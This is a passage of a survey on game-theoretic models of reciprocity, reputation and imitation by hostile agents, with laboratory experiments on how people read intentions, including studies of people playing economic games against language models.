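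Rotemberg assumes instead that most people are mildly altruistic and expect others to be so too. Each responder has a minimum level of altruism that she finds acceptable. She keeps her goodwill unless the offer shows that the proposer falls below her minimum, and then she becomes angry. With $x_r$ for her income, $x_p$ for the proposer's and $a_r$ for her altruism, her utility is

$$W_r=\begin{cases}x_r+a_r x_p & \text{if she is not angry,}\\ x_r-x_p & \text{if she is.}\end{cases}$$

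An angry responder rejects anything less than an even split. Rotemberg compares the responder to a classical statistician who keeps the null hypothesis that the other person is decent enough until the evidence rejects it.

Rotemberg computes an equilibrium for a pie of $10, with offers in whole dollars and responders whose minimum levels for the proposer's altruism are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. A proposer with an altruism of about 0.175 is indifferent between offering $5, which everyone accepts, and offering $4, which 88% accept. The same calculation puts the boundary between offers of $4 and $3 at about 0.155. An offer of $4 therefore shows that the proposer's altruism lies between about 0.155 and 0.175. A responder with a minimum of 0.17 accepts $4 because the proposer's altruism might be at least that high, although most proposers in that range fall short. She rejects $3 because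 no proposer with an altruism above about 0.155 would offer it.

In Levine's model, the responder reacts to the average altruism of people who offer $4, whereas in Rotemberg's she reacts to the most altruistic person who could have offered it. She therefore gives people the benefit of the doubt, and her goodwill can collapse after a small change in the offer. However, to explain why some proposers make low offers that lose them money on average, Rotemberg has to assume that these proposers like taking risks.

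### Reciprocity as the hidden type

Sohn and Wu (2021), in *Reciprocity with Uncertainty About Others*, instead make the sensitivity parameter in Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model private. A more sensitive player reacts more strongly to how others behave, but is no nicer. A player with a sensitivity of zero is selfish.

After each move, players in this model use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about types, based on the strategies that each type was following from the start. To judge kindness, they also revise their beliefs about strategies, treating every past move as deliberate, as in the 2004 model.

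Suppose that 60% of first movers are reciprocal and cooperate, while the other 40% are selfish and defect. A second mover who sees cooperation becomes certain that the first mover is reciprocal. When she judges how kind he was, she also replaces his strategy with one in which every type cooperates. She must keep these two updates separate, because applying Bayes' rule to the revised strategy would leave her belief that he is reciprocal at 60%.

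### Cooperating with a stranger

Sensitivities can also be private in the sequential prisoner's dilemma from the previous section. The second mover is reciprocal, with sensitivity *Y*, with probability *p*, and is otherwise selfish. The first mover doesn't know which type the second mover is.

Consider an equilibrium in which a reciprocal second mover returns cooperation and a selfish one exploits it. The first mover's cooperation then gives her 3 − *p* on average, just as it did when he was unsure what a known second mover would do. The earlier calculation carries over, so his move has a kindness of 1 − *p*/2, and a reciprocal second mover returns it if

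$$Y\ge\frac{1}{2-p}.$$

When *p* is 1, the first mover knows that the second mover is reciprocal, and the threshold is 1, as in Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model. When half of second movers are reciprocal, the threshold falls to 2/3. Sohn and Wu explain that the second mover is more grateful because the first mover risked meeting a selfish player.

The algebra supports a slightly different explanation. His cooperation counts as kinder because it gives her a larger payoff on average, including the 3 she would have taken if she had been selfish. If being exploited left him with 0.9 instead of 0, he would risk much less by cooperating, but the kindness of his move would still be 1 − *p*/2.

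Private types also remove an awkward feature of the original model, in which a second mover with a sensitivity of 0.8 had to return cooperation exactly three quarters of the time. When the first mover can't see her type, the second mover can return cooperation every time, as long as no more than three quarters of second movers are reciprocal. If 60% are, there is an equilibrium in which both players cooperate in 60% of interactions. If the first mover could see her type, both would cooperate in at most 45% of interactions, because a reciprocal second mover would return cooperation only three quarters of the time.

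Whether his cooperation reveals his type depends on *p*. If at least half of second movers are reciprocal, cooperating earns him at least 2*p* ≥ 1 on average, so even a selfish first mover cooperates. Because both types cooperate, she learns nothing about which type he is. If fewer than half are reciprocal, a selfish first mover defects, but a reciprocal one may still cooperate if most first movers are reciprocal and he is sensitive enough. His cooperation then shows her that he is reciprocal. With 80% of first movers and 40% of second movers reciprocal, the sensitivity thresholds are about 0.21 for him and 0.625 for her. The kindness of his cooperation is 1 − *p*/2 whichever type he is, so she can owe a selfish first mover as much gratitude as a reciprocal one.

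### Investing under the threat of punishment

In Sohn and Wu's investment game, an investor can keep her money, which gives her 3 and an entrepreneur 0. If she invests, he can share the gains, which gives each of them 2, or grab everything. If he grabs everything, she can accept it, which leaves her with 0 and him with 4, or punish him, which leaves her with −1 and him with 0. The entrepreneur is selfish. With probability *p*, the investor is reciprocal with sensitivity *Y*; otherwise, she is selfish.

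A selfish investor always keeps her money, because 3 is the most she can get. So if an investor invests, the entrepreneur's probability that she is reciprocal rises from *p* to 1.

The rest follows by working backwards from her choice. If he grabs and she plans to punish, he leaves her with −1 when he could have left her with 2, so his kindness is −3/2. Her kindness is 2 if she lets it go and −2 if she punishes. Punishing is worth −1 + 3*Y* to her and letting it go is worth −3*Y*, so she punishes if *Y* is at least 1/6. In that case he can foresee the punishment, so he shares.

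At the start, investing gives him 2 instead of 0, so it has a kindness of 1 and keeping has a kindness of −1. His plan to share matters only if she invests, which happens with probability *p*. From his point of view, sharing gives an investor 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p* on average, and grabbing gives her 3(1 − *p*) − *p*. The difference is 3*p*, so the kindness of his plan is half of that. She invests if

$$2+\frac{3p}{2}Y\ge3-\frac{3p}{2}Y,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad Y\ge\frac{1}{3p}.$$

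The threshold is 1/3 when types are known, but rises to 2/3 when they are unknown and only half of investors are reciprocal. Uncertainty makes cooperation harder to start here because the entrepreneur gets less credit for a promise that would usually make no difference.

The thresholds shift in both games because the models assume that players judge another's kindness by its average effect over all the types they themselves might have been, even though they know their own type. If the reciprocal second mover and the reciprocal investor counted only the effect on themselves, the thresholds would stay at 1 and 1/3.

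Sohn and Wu defend the choice with the example of a couple, Ann and Bob, who want to meet at one of two events. Ann has 100 equally likely types, 99 of which go to the event that Bob chooses. If she is the hundredth type and they miss each other, she shouldn't call him unkind, because he did the best he could with what he knew. This argument works well for the prisoner's dilemma, where the first mover acts without knowing the other player's type. It works less well for the investment game, because the entrepreneur has already learned the investor's type from the investment when he decides whether to share.

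### Reciprocal is not the same as benevolent

The entrepreneur has learned that the investor treats people as they treat her, not that she wishes him well. If he grabs, she will give up 1 to make him lose 4.

A benevolent investor, by contrast, puts a fixed positive weight *w* on the other player's income, whatever he does. After a grab, letting it go is worth 4*w* to her and punishing is worth −1, so she never punishes. He can safely grab, and she knows it, so she invests only if 4*w* is at least 3. An investor with a weight of 0.8 would invest. Her first move is the same as the reciprocal investor's, but grabbing earns him 4 if she is benevolent and 0 if she is reciprocal, while sharing earns him 2 in either case. He should therefore share unless he thinks she is more likely to be benevolent than reciprocal.

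Levine's altruists lie between these two, because part of their goodwill is fixed and part depends on whom they think they are facing. But a Levine altruist would pay only about 8 cents to take a dollar from a player known to be spiteful. A sufficiently sensitive reciprocal player would pay much more, and might do so because he has misjudged the other player's intentions.

Guilt is another possible type, and it can look like reciprocity too. A guilt-averse player dislikes leaving someone with less than that person expected. In the trust game from the previous section, a second mover who keeps gets 3 and leaves the sender with −1, while returning gives each of them 1. Suppose she believes he expected her to return with probability *q*. He then expected a payoff of 2*q* − 1, so keeping disappoints him by 2*q*. If each unit of disappointment lowers her utility by *g*, she returns when *gq* is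 at least 1. If *g* is 1.5, she returns when *q* is at least two thirds. High expectations make a reciprocal player less willing to return, as in the prisoner's dilemma. With a sensitivity of 1, she returns only if *q* is at most one half. One return therefore can't show which motive a player has, but seeing whether she returns to senders with high expectations and to senders with low ones could.

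Attanasi and colleagues study the trust game when guilt sensitivities are private and players also differ in what they believe about one another's beliefs. They characterize equilibria in which trust occurs with positive probability, so a sender may trust without knowing how guilty the other player would feel. The working-paper version, Attanasi, Battigalli and Manzoni (2013), also shows that the set of equilibria changes with the highest guilt sensitivity players consider possible, which means the sender has to consider the whole range of people he might be facing.

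### When uncertainty helps and when it hurts

In the journal version of their paper, Sohn and Wu (2022) report that uncertainty can either strengthen or weaken reciprocal behaviour. The weakening is most dramatic in a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before, but with both players moving at once. The players' sensitivities are spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.95. If they know each other's types, both cooperate whenever both sensitivities are at least 0.5, which happens 81% of the time.

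Among strangers, nobody cooperates. Each player knows that the other has a 10% chance of being below 0.5 and defecting. This makes the other seem less kind on average, so the threshold for cooperating rises to 0.625. At that threshold, 35% of players would defect, which raises the threshold to about 1.67, and nobody reaches that. Nearly all of these players would have cooperated with a partner they knew to be reciprocal.

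Players can also cooperate more when they don't know each other's sensitivity to reciprocity. Sohn and Wu consider a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 5, mutual defection gives each 0.1, and a lone defector gets 9.9 while the cooperator gets 0. Sensitivities are uniformly distributed between 0.1 and 1.6. Both players cooperate 64% of the time when they know each other's sensitivity and about 67% when they don't. A stranger who might defect seems less kind, but cooperating with him is also more generous, and the second effect is slightly stronger in this example.

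The gain is larger in their public goods game. Three players have 20 tokens each, and each token contributed pays half a token to every player. If 80% of players are reciprocal and sensitive enough to contribute under uncertainty, strangers contribute 48 of the 60 tokens on average. Acquaintances contribute about 31 on average, because reciprocal players who know each other's types contribute only when all three are reciprocal.

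### What the observer must already know

To get the 55% for the centipede game, Levine needed a complete list of types, each type's share of the population, and the probability that each type would pass, and any of these inputs can be wrong.

If the list of types is incomplete, Bayes' rule can make an observer certain of something false. An entrepreneur who considers only selfish and reciprocal investors becomes sure that anyone who invests is reciprocal. He would be just as sure if the investor were benevolent, and sharing would keep him from discovering the mistake.

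The strategies of each type are a bigger problem, because the same list of types can support several equilibria. With Levine's estimates, only spiteful proposers demand $7 in one equilibrium, while all proposers do in another. A $7 demand therefore proves spite in the first equilibrium but leaves its probability at 20% in the second. Levine could tell which equilibrium fitted better because he had 130 demands, but a responder facing one proposer sees only one. The second equilibrium also depends on how responders would interpret a $10 demand, which no proposer makes in that equilibrium. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what to believe after a move with zero probability, so Levine assumes that responders would attribute the demand to a spiteful proposer.

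Players may also choose moves that hide the other side's type. In Sohn and Wu's ultimatum game, a selfish proposer faces a responder who is either selfish or reciprocal with a sensitivity of 1. Offering nothing would reveal the responder's type, since only a selfish responder accepts. Both types accept an offer of about 22% of the pie, so that offer reveals nothing. If more than about 22% of responders are reciprocal, the proposer earns more from the second offer and therefore chooses not to learn the responder's type.

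The remaining assumption is that everyone shares the same prior. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) drops this assumption for a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which players differ in altruism and choose at the same time. In one example, mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the cooperator gets −2. The weight each player puts on the other's payoff is drawn uniformly from 1/3 to 1. The same people, facing the same payoffs, all cooperate if everyone expects cooperation and all defect if everyone expects defection.

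A player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability *q* cooperates if his own altruism is at least (2 − *q*)/(2 + *q*). A player with an altruism of 0.5 who is 90% sure the other will cooperate has a cutoff of about 0.38, so he cooperates. A player with an altruism of 0.85 who thinks cooperation is only 10% likely has a cutoff of about 0.90, so he defects. An observer who assumed that both had the same expectations would wrongly conclude that the first player was more altruistic.

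## Models in which a hostile player imitates a friendly one

Many normal players in Levine's centipede game pass for the money, which makes a pass weaker evidence of goodwill. A hostile player can have a stronger reason to make friendly moves if those moves lead others to trust her with more later. She can then behave well for as long as she values that trust more than the harm she could do at once.

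Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) analyses this problem for a decision maker who must rely on an adviser with uncertain motives. The adviser knows which of two actions is right. A friend wants the decision maker to take that action and tells the truth, while an enemy wants the opposite. An enemy who lies does damage once and loses her credibility, but telling the truth makes the decision maker trust her more next time. She therefore gives accurate advice while little is at stake and "cashes in", in Sobel's term, by lying once a decision is important enough to be worth her reputation. The decision maker knows that an enemy would do this, so accurate advice earns only partial trust.

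### A small task before a large one

Suppose a principal has two tasks, worth 1 and 10, and an agent who is friendly with probability 0.4. She can delegate each task or leave it undone. She gains a delegated task's value if the agent helps and loses the same amount if he harms her. A friendly agent always helps, while a hostile agent gains the task's value by doing harm and nothing by helping.

Nothing follows the large task, so a hostile agent will certainly do harm there. The principal therefore delegates the large task only if she thinks the agent is at least 50% likely to be friendly.

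In equilibrium, a hostile agent must sometimes help and sometimes do harm on the small task. If hostile agents always did harm on it, helping would prove that an agent was friendly, and the principal would be certain to delegate the large task to him. A hostile agent would then do better to help now and take 10 later. If hostile agents always helped, the principal's belief would stay at 0.4 and she would never delegate the large task, so a hostile agent would do better to do harm now and take 1.

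Let *h* be the probability that a hostile agent helps with the small task, and *d* the probability that the principal then delegates the large one. Both players have to be willing to go either way, which requires

$$\frac{0.4}{0.4+0.6h}=\frac12,\qquad 10d=1.$$

The principal is indifferent about delegating the large task when the left-hand equation holds, and a hostile agent is indifferent between helping and harming on the small task when the right-hand one holds. So a hostile agent helps on the small task with probability 2/3. After seeing help, the principal raises her probability that the agent is friendly only from 0.4 to 1/2, and she delegates the large task with probability 1/10. If the agent does harm on the small task, she knows it is hostile and delegates nothing more.

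The principal is right to hand over the small task. The agent helps with it 80% of the time, so she gains 0.6 on average. If there were no large task, every hostile agent would do harm on the small one, and she would lose 0.2 on average. But she gains nothing on average from the large task. If she could see the agent's type, she would gain 4.4 from the two tasks together. Imitation also hurts the friendly agent, who always helps but gets the large task only one time in ten.

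Now suppose the agent is friendly with probability 0.9. If hostile agents always help on the small task, helping has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the principal's belief stays at 0.9, which is high enough for her to delegate the large task. A hostile agent then gets 10 by waiting, instead of 1 by doing harm at once, so he always helps on the small task. If the principal hired a thousand such agents, all of them would help on the small task, and about a hundred would then harm her on the large one.

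A longer record doesn't necessarily help the principal identify a hostile agent. If the prior is again 0.4 and a still smaller task, worth 0.1, is added at the start, a hostile agent who did harm there would gain 0.1 and give himself away. By helping, he reaches the two remaining tasks, which are worth 1 to him, so he always helps. The principal sees one more good act, but her belief after the first task is still 0.4.

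Early tasks do make her more willing to delegate. As long as the tasks never get smaller, each one added at the start halves the probability of friendliness she needs before delegating the first. She needs 1/2 for a single task, 1/4 for the first of two, and about 1/1000 for the first of ten. With ten tasks ahead, even an agent who is almost certainly hostile can be worth hiring for the first, because he will probably behave well on it.

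### Cooperation until the last few rounds

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, found the same pattern among players who are selfish but not hostile. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma a known number of times. In each round, both get 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *a*, which is more than 1, and the cooperator gets *b*, which is negative. If both are known to be rational and selfish, they defect in every round, because neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. In experiments, however, people tend to cooperate for a while.

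The paper's remedy is to suppose that the second player sees a small probability that the first can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. If a rational first player departs from tit-for-tat, he reveals that he isn't limited to it, and both players then defect until the end. The departure therefore earns him at most *a*. If he keeps imitating tit-for-tat, his minimum future earnings rise with the number of rounds left, because the second player will want to go on cooperating with someone who may really be limited to it.

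With *n* rounds left and a probability *q* that he is the tit-for-tat player, imitation is certain if

$$n>\frac{2a-4b+2q}{q}.$$

For *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −1, a 10% initial probability that the first player is a genuine tit-for-tat player guarantees that a hostile one will imitate tit-for-tat until 72 rounds remain. A 1% probability guarantees imitation until 702 remain. These numbers don't depend on the length of the game. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the second player could therefore watch more than 9,000 rounds of faultless tit-for-tat and still think it 1% likely that the first player is genuine. Imitation probably continues until much closer to the end, since Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose. Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* found in a laboratory test that the model predicts behaviour fairly well.

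Cooperation can continue even if the second player isn't fooled. Suppose she knows that the first player is rational, but he isn't sure that she knows. He keeps playing tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving her, and she pretends to be deceived because she earns more that way. Cooperation collapses only if his rationality is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

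The imitation in this model ends with an ordinary defection, after many rounds of cooperation that leave both players better off, whereas in Sobel's model it ends with an act that the imitator wanted all along. In the middle of either game, an observer sees a player who has behaved well every time.

The results depend on which type the imitator can copy. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9* of an MIT game theory course, illustrates this with an established firm that faces a series of possible competitors. If there is a small probability that the firm always fights entrants, competitors stay out until the last few rounds. A small probability that it always accommodates them has no effect, because the firm gains nothing by copying that type. Kreps and colleagues found something similar when players are unsure whether an opponent enjoys mutual cooperation. If only one player's tastes are in doubt,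 both players defect throughout. If both players' tastes are in doubt, they can cooperate until near the end, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they will.

### When the right action looks hostile

A well-meaning agent also cares what her moves reveal, and this can make her behave worse. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, adapts Sobel's game so that the bad adviser is biased towards one particular action, known to everyone, rather than wanting whatever is wrong.

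One of Morris's examples is an investor whose financial adviser may have surplus stock to sell. An honest adviser wants what the investor wants, while a biased one always wants him to invest more. Suppose each type is equally likely and the adviser's information is right three quarters of the time. If honest advisers report truthfully and biased ones always recommend buying, Bayes' rule gives the following results.

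| Recommendation | What happens to the asset | Probability that the adviser is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Don't buy | Does badly | 100% |
| Don't buy | Does well | 100% |
| Buy | Does well | 43% |
| Buy | Does badly | 20% |

An honest adviser's reputation falls from 50% to 43% when she correctly recommends buying, and giving the wrong advice would have been better for her reputation. This matters to her even if she doesn't value reputation for its own sake, because she wants her future advice to help the investor, and it can do so only if he believes it.

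An honest adviser whose information favours buying therefore has to weigh helping the investor decide well now against being believed later. With these numbers and Morris's payoffs, she stops always telling the truth once the later decision matters about twelve times as much as the present one. If the later decision matters enough, the investor learns nothing about the asset or the adviser from the first recommendation. This is because the more often honest advisers avoid saying "buy", the more saying it suggests bias, until even a biased adviser gains nothing by saying it.

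Morris points out that this distortion does not arise in Sobel's version. The enemy there wants the wrong decision, whatever that is, and so favours no particular recommendation. Telling the truth therefore never damages a friend's reputation. The distortion arises when observers associate hostility with one kind of act and that act is sometimes right.

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) extends the problem to a case in which concern for reputation destroys all the gains from dealing with a good agent. In the example, as set out in *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008), a mechanic serves a series of customers. Each customer's car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair gives the customer a payoff of *u* and the wrong one a payoff of −*w*, where *w* is larger than *u*. A good mechanic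 has the same payoffs as the customer, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later customers see which repairs the mechanic made but not whether they were right.

In an example with *u* = 1 and *w* = 2, there is initially a 1% chance that the mechanic is bad. An honest mechanic replaces half the engines and a bad one replaces all of them, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. A customer who expects a good mechanic to be honest will hire the mechanic as long as the probability that he is bad is at most 2/3. Eight replacements in a row push that probability above 2/3.

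Suppose a good mechanic has correctly replaced seven engines in a row, and the eighth car needs a new engine too. If he replaces it, he will never work again. If he does a useless tune-up, he loses 2 today instead of gaining 1, but he proves that he is good, because a bad mechanic never does tune-ups. According to a formula in *Lecture 10* (Wolitzky, 2024), he prefers the tune-up if his discount factor is above 3/4, meaning that he values a payoff from the next customer at more than three quarters of the same payoff today.

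The eighth customer expects a good mechanic to give her a tune-up whatever her car needs, and a bad one to replace her engine whatever it needs, so she stays away. Seven engine replacements in a row are therefore enough to end a good mechanic's career, and after six he is already tempted to give the next customer a tune-up whatever her car needs. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, back to the first, so he never gets a job even though everyone is 99% sure that he is good.

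The full unravelling depends on the assumption that customers always hire a mechanic who has proved himself good. Without that assumption, the mechanic may sometimes find work, but Wolitzky reports that his average payoff still goes to zero as he becomes more patient.

According to Ely and colleagues, the result mainly requires that customers be free to stay away and that any conduct good enough to attract them carry some risk of looking bad. The result still holds if customers learn whether earlier repairs worked, unless that information is perfectly accurate. It also holds if some mechanics can only make the right repair, unless these mechanics are much more common than bad ones.

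The customers' short horizon also contributes to the losses, because each customer hires the mechanic once and has no reason to take a risk so that later customers can learn. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses are avoidable when everyone has long-run objectives. A principal who expects to use the same agent for years has such an objective, so it can be worth hiring him after seven engine replacements just to see what he does.

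### Noise and the decay of reputations

In all these models, an impostor's reputation lasts as long as it is useful. However, *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that a player cannot keep up a false reputation forever when observers see only noisy signals of the player's actions. The player is either a committed type, who behaves the same way in every round, or a normal type, who does whatever benefits her most. If she is normal, observers eventually become practically certain of it.

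The working-paper version, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), sets out the conditions:

- The game never ends, and the player's type never changes.
- Observers see a noisy signal of her conduct, and any signal can follow any conduct.
- With enough signals, observers could identify any fixed way of behaving.
- Observers have a single best response to the committed type's conduct.
- When observers respond in that way, a normal player would gain in the current round by behaving differently.

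The proof relies on a player's temptation to misbehave growing with her reputation. Suppose a good signal follows good conduct 80% of the time and bad conduct 40% of the time. Observers are 99% sure that the player is committed to good conduct, and they expect a normal player to misbehave. One bad signal lowers their confidence only to about 97%, because even a committed player produces bad signals 20% of the time. A lapse therefore does little harm to a trusted player's reputation, so she will sometimes misbehave.

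The normal player can't avoid detection by never lapsing. If observers expected her to behave exactly like a committed player, they would ignore the signals, and she could then misbehave without hurting her reputation. So she continues to lapse, and the evidence accumulates. If she misbehaved in every round, observers' belief that she is committed would fall to even odds after about twelve rounds on average. In equilibrium she lapses less often, but observers still eventually learn that she isn't committed.

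This result depends on noise. If observers saw the hostile player's conduct perfectly, a single lapse would expose her, and the threat of exposure could keep her behaving well for ever.

The observers in this model each play only once. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) extends the result to a single long-lived observer whose beliefs the player can't see, which is closer to a principal's position. It also shows that a reputation disappears at a rate that holds across all equilibria.

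The theorem nevertheless gives little protection against one large act of harm. It relies on evidence accumulating from many small lapses, which a player commits because each round offers a small temptation. The hostile agent with a prior of 0.9 gains only 1 from early harm and 10 from waiting, so he behaves exactly like a friendly agent until the large task, and a record of his earlier actions can't reveal him. His game also ends, which violates the theorem's first condition. Adding noise wouldn't reveal him either, because signals can't distinguish two types that behave identically.

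Even where the conditions hold, a normal player can do well before observers learn her type. Wolitzky explains that a patient player's average payoff depends mostly on the early part of the game, when her reputation is still good. Reputations can also last if something keeps renewing the observers' uncertainty, such as a small chance in each round that a new player has taken over.

Wolitzky describes a model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz in which observers remember only a limited number of past rounds, so a player can regain their trust after exploiting them. The player exploits them whenever they remember no earlier exploitation, which means that a clean record in this model is a sign that exploitation is about to happen. The player then rebuilds their trust until the record is clean again.

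### Moves that are costly to copy

What would have told the principal something about her agent is a first move that a hostile agent would not want to copy. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the worth of the first and second tasks, and let *c* be any further cost that helping imposes on a hostile agent but not on a friendly one. Help on the first task proves friendliness if

$$s_1+c>s_2.$$

A hostile agent would then prefer to do harm immediately, even if helping guaranteed it the second task. In the original example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 10, which is why good conduct was such weak evidence.

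The principal can change any of the three numbers. She can make the second task smaller, so that a hostile agent gains less by waiting. She can look for a kind of help that reduces a hostile agent's payoff by more than 9, perhaps because it requires giving up the means of doing harm later. Or she can raise the stakes of the first task. If that task is worth 12, every hostile agent does harm immediately, so help proves that an agent is friendly.

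Getting this proof lowers the principal's total payoff. At a prior of 0.4, she loses 2.4 on average on the task worth 12 and makes 4 on average on the task worth 10, for a total of 1.6. If the first task were worth 9, hostile agents would still help two thirds of the time, and she would make 5.4 in total but learn much less. Morris separates these two benefits of watching an agent. The discipline effect is the better behaviour of a bad agent who wants to look good, and the sorting effect is what the principal learns. In this example, strengthening one effect weakens the other. In *Good Lies*, Pavesi and Scotti (2019) find a similar trade-off for experts who may lack skill or be biased. If all experts tell the truth, the decision maker learns how able they are but nothing about their bias, which some misreporting would reveal.

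Words alone are poor evidence because anyone can say them. In Morris's model, stronger reputational concerns make honest advice less informative. The decision maker could learn more by letting the adviser make the decision, because a good adviser who cared enough about her reputation could choose an action so far from the biased adviser's favourite that a biased adviser would refuse to match it. Checkable evidence also helps. If the adviser could later prove what she had known, fear of exposure could keep both types truthful, although the decision maker would then learn nothing about which type she was.

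An act that the agent believes nobody will ever see is informative for a different reason. A hostile agent doesn't expect unseen good conduct to win him the second task, so he has no reason to forgo the gain from harm. The principal learns from such an act only if she sees it after all.

A move that a hostile player would lose by copying can still be useless to the principal. A tune-up proves that the mechanic has good intentions, since no bad mechanic would do one, but it doesn't help a customer whose car needs a new engine.

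## Laboratory experiments on how people read intentions

The models in the last three sections make different assumptions about whether people who are helped or hurt react to the result, the intention behind the move, or the mover's type. To find out which, experimenters hold the result fixed and change something else about the move, such as what the mover could have done instead.

### The same offer with different alternatives

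*On the Nature of Fair Behaviour* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) reports an experiment with four small ultimatum games. In each game, the proposer chose between two divisions of 10 points. One gave the proposer 8 and the responder 2, and the other varied from game to game. Responders who cared only about payoffs would reject the 8/2 division equally often in all four games.

In *Testing theories of fairness*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) report that responders rejected a division of 8 points for the proposer and 2 for themselves 44% of the time when the proposer could have chosen an even split, but only 9% when the proposer's alternative was to keep all 10 points. Rejection rates in the other two games fell in between. Jordi Brandts and Carles Solà found a similar pattern in 2001.

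The drop in the rejection rate from 44% to 9% contradicts inequity-aversion models, in which people dislike unequal payoffs whatever caused them. The remaining 9% is a smaller problem for models based purely on intentions. If the proposer expects the responder to accept, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's midpoint formula gives an 8/2 offer a kindness of −1.5 when the alternative is an even split and +1 when the alternative gives the responder nothing. Responders who cared only about intentions would not reject the second offer, but a few did reject it, probably because they disliked the unequal payoffs.

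### Moves made by dice and computers

A stronger test removes the mover's choice altogether. In 1995, Sally Blount compared ultimatum offers from people with offers from a random device, and responders were more willing to accept low offers from the device. Falk and colleagues point out two weaknesses in her study. Subjects who faced human offers had to decide both as proposers and as responders before learning which role would count, so they had already considered the proposer's position. In another treatment, the experimenters secretly made the offers themselves, and some subjects may have noticed.

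Alan Sanfey and colleagues found in a 2003 brain-imaging study that responders also rejected low offers from people more often than the same offers from a computer. Rejections of low offers correlated with activity in the anterior insula, which researchers associate with emotions such as anger. But if nobody receives the computer's share, rejecting its offer punishes nobody, so responders might accept its low offers whatever they think about its intentions.

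In Falk and colleagues' 2008 experiment, a real person gained or lost from every move, even when dice determined it. The 112 subjects, all students in Zurich, played a "moonlighting game" once. Both players start with 12 points, worth one Swiss franc each. The first player can take up to 6 points from the second or give up to 6, and the experimenter triples any points given. The second player can then give the first up to 18 points or spend up to 6 to reduce the first player's total. Each point spent this way destroys three of the first player's.

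In one treatment, the first player chose his own move. In the other, an experimenter chose the first player's move by rolling two dice in front of the second player. The odds of each move matched how often people had chosen it in an earlier experiment. Second players in both treatments saw these odds, so they had the same reason to expect each move. The second players committed to a response to every possible move before learning the actual one.

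| | First player chose | Dice chose |
|---|---|---|
| Average punishment for taking 6 points | 8.09 | 1.43 |
| Average reward for giving 6 points | 6.55 | 1.39 |
| Second players who never rewarded or punished | 0% | 30% |
| Second players who rewarded giving or punished taking | 76% | 39% |

The remaining second players followed no clear pattern. On average, each extra point the first player gave raised his income from the second player's response by about 1.2 points if he had chosen the move and 0.3 points if dice had determined it. The median second player did nothing in response to any move determined by dice.

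People therefore reacted mostly to the choice and slightly to the payoffs, as in Falk and Fischbacher's model. But the experiment doesn't show what they inferred from the choice. Choosing to take 6 points reveals an unkind intention in Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model and an unkind type in Levine's. A dice roll reveals neither, so both models predict weaker reactions to it.

The method may also exaggerate the effect. A referee suggested that people may get angry about a bad roll only when it happens to them, whereas these second players had to imagine it. If so, the experiment understates how strongly people react to bad luck.

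Models that give each player a single sensitivity parameter fit the individual responses poorly. When the first player chose his own move, 21% of second players rewarded kindness but never punished unkindness, and 15% did the reverse.

### Language models as the other player

Unlike dice, a language model responds to its situation, so it is less obvious whether people will treat its moves as intentional.

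*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment with 3,552 people. Players were less fair, trusting, trustworthy and cooperative, and coordinated less well, when ChatGPT made decisions in place of a human partner. They may have suspected ChatGPT of bad intentions, thought it had no intentions at all and so felt no kindness to repay, or simply expected it to play differently from a human.

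Other experiments make general suspicion a less likely explanation. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found that people expected model opponents to be rational and cooperative. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) measured which divisions of money people consider appropriate in a dictator game. Participants rated an even split most appropriate whether a person or a language model made the decision, but ratings of some other divisions changed when a model was involved.

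People also distinguish between AI agents that behave differently. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people cooperated with fair agents about as much as with other people, but less with selfish or altruistic agents. The results were the same when the experimenters didn't reveal whether a partner was a machine. People may have cooperated less with the altruistic agents because they thought they could safely exploit them, like the benevolent investor in the earlier example. The agents also communicated with their human partners, so people may have been reacting to their words as well as their moves.

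None of this shows that people attribute intentions to language models. Someone can cooperate with an agent because they have learned that it is reliable, without thinking it means well. Falk and colleagues' four ultimatum games suggest a better test. A model could offer the same 8/2 division to two groups, one knowing that the model could have offered an even split and the other knowing that it couldn't. If the first group rejected the offer more often, they would be treating the model's choice as they treat a person's.

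### Bad luck and bad intentions

People often have only partial control over the results of their actions. Experiments in which dice make the first player's whole decision remove both his control and his intention, so they can't show which of the two matters.

In 2007, Gary Charness and David I. Levine ran a one-shot experiment in which luck could give a well-meant choice a bad result or an ill-meant choice a good one. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, combine the results of its two treatments. When a partner meant well, 23 of 39 subjects (59%) rewarded him if the result was good, but only 15 of 53 (28%) did if bad luck made the result bad.

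*Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) measured the effects of luck, control and intention separately. Its 180 subjects formed 30 pairs in each of three conditions. In the main condition, the first player divided $10 by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. Four faces of the selfish die gave the first player all the money, one gave an even split, and one gave the second player everything. Of the other two dice, one favoured an even split and the other a generous division, but each die could produce all three results.

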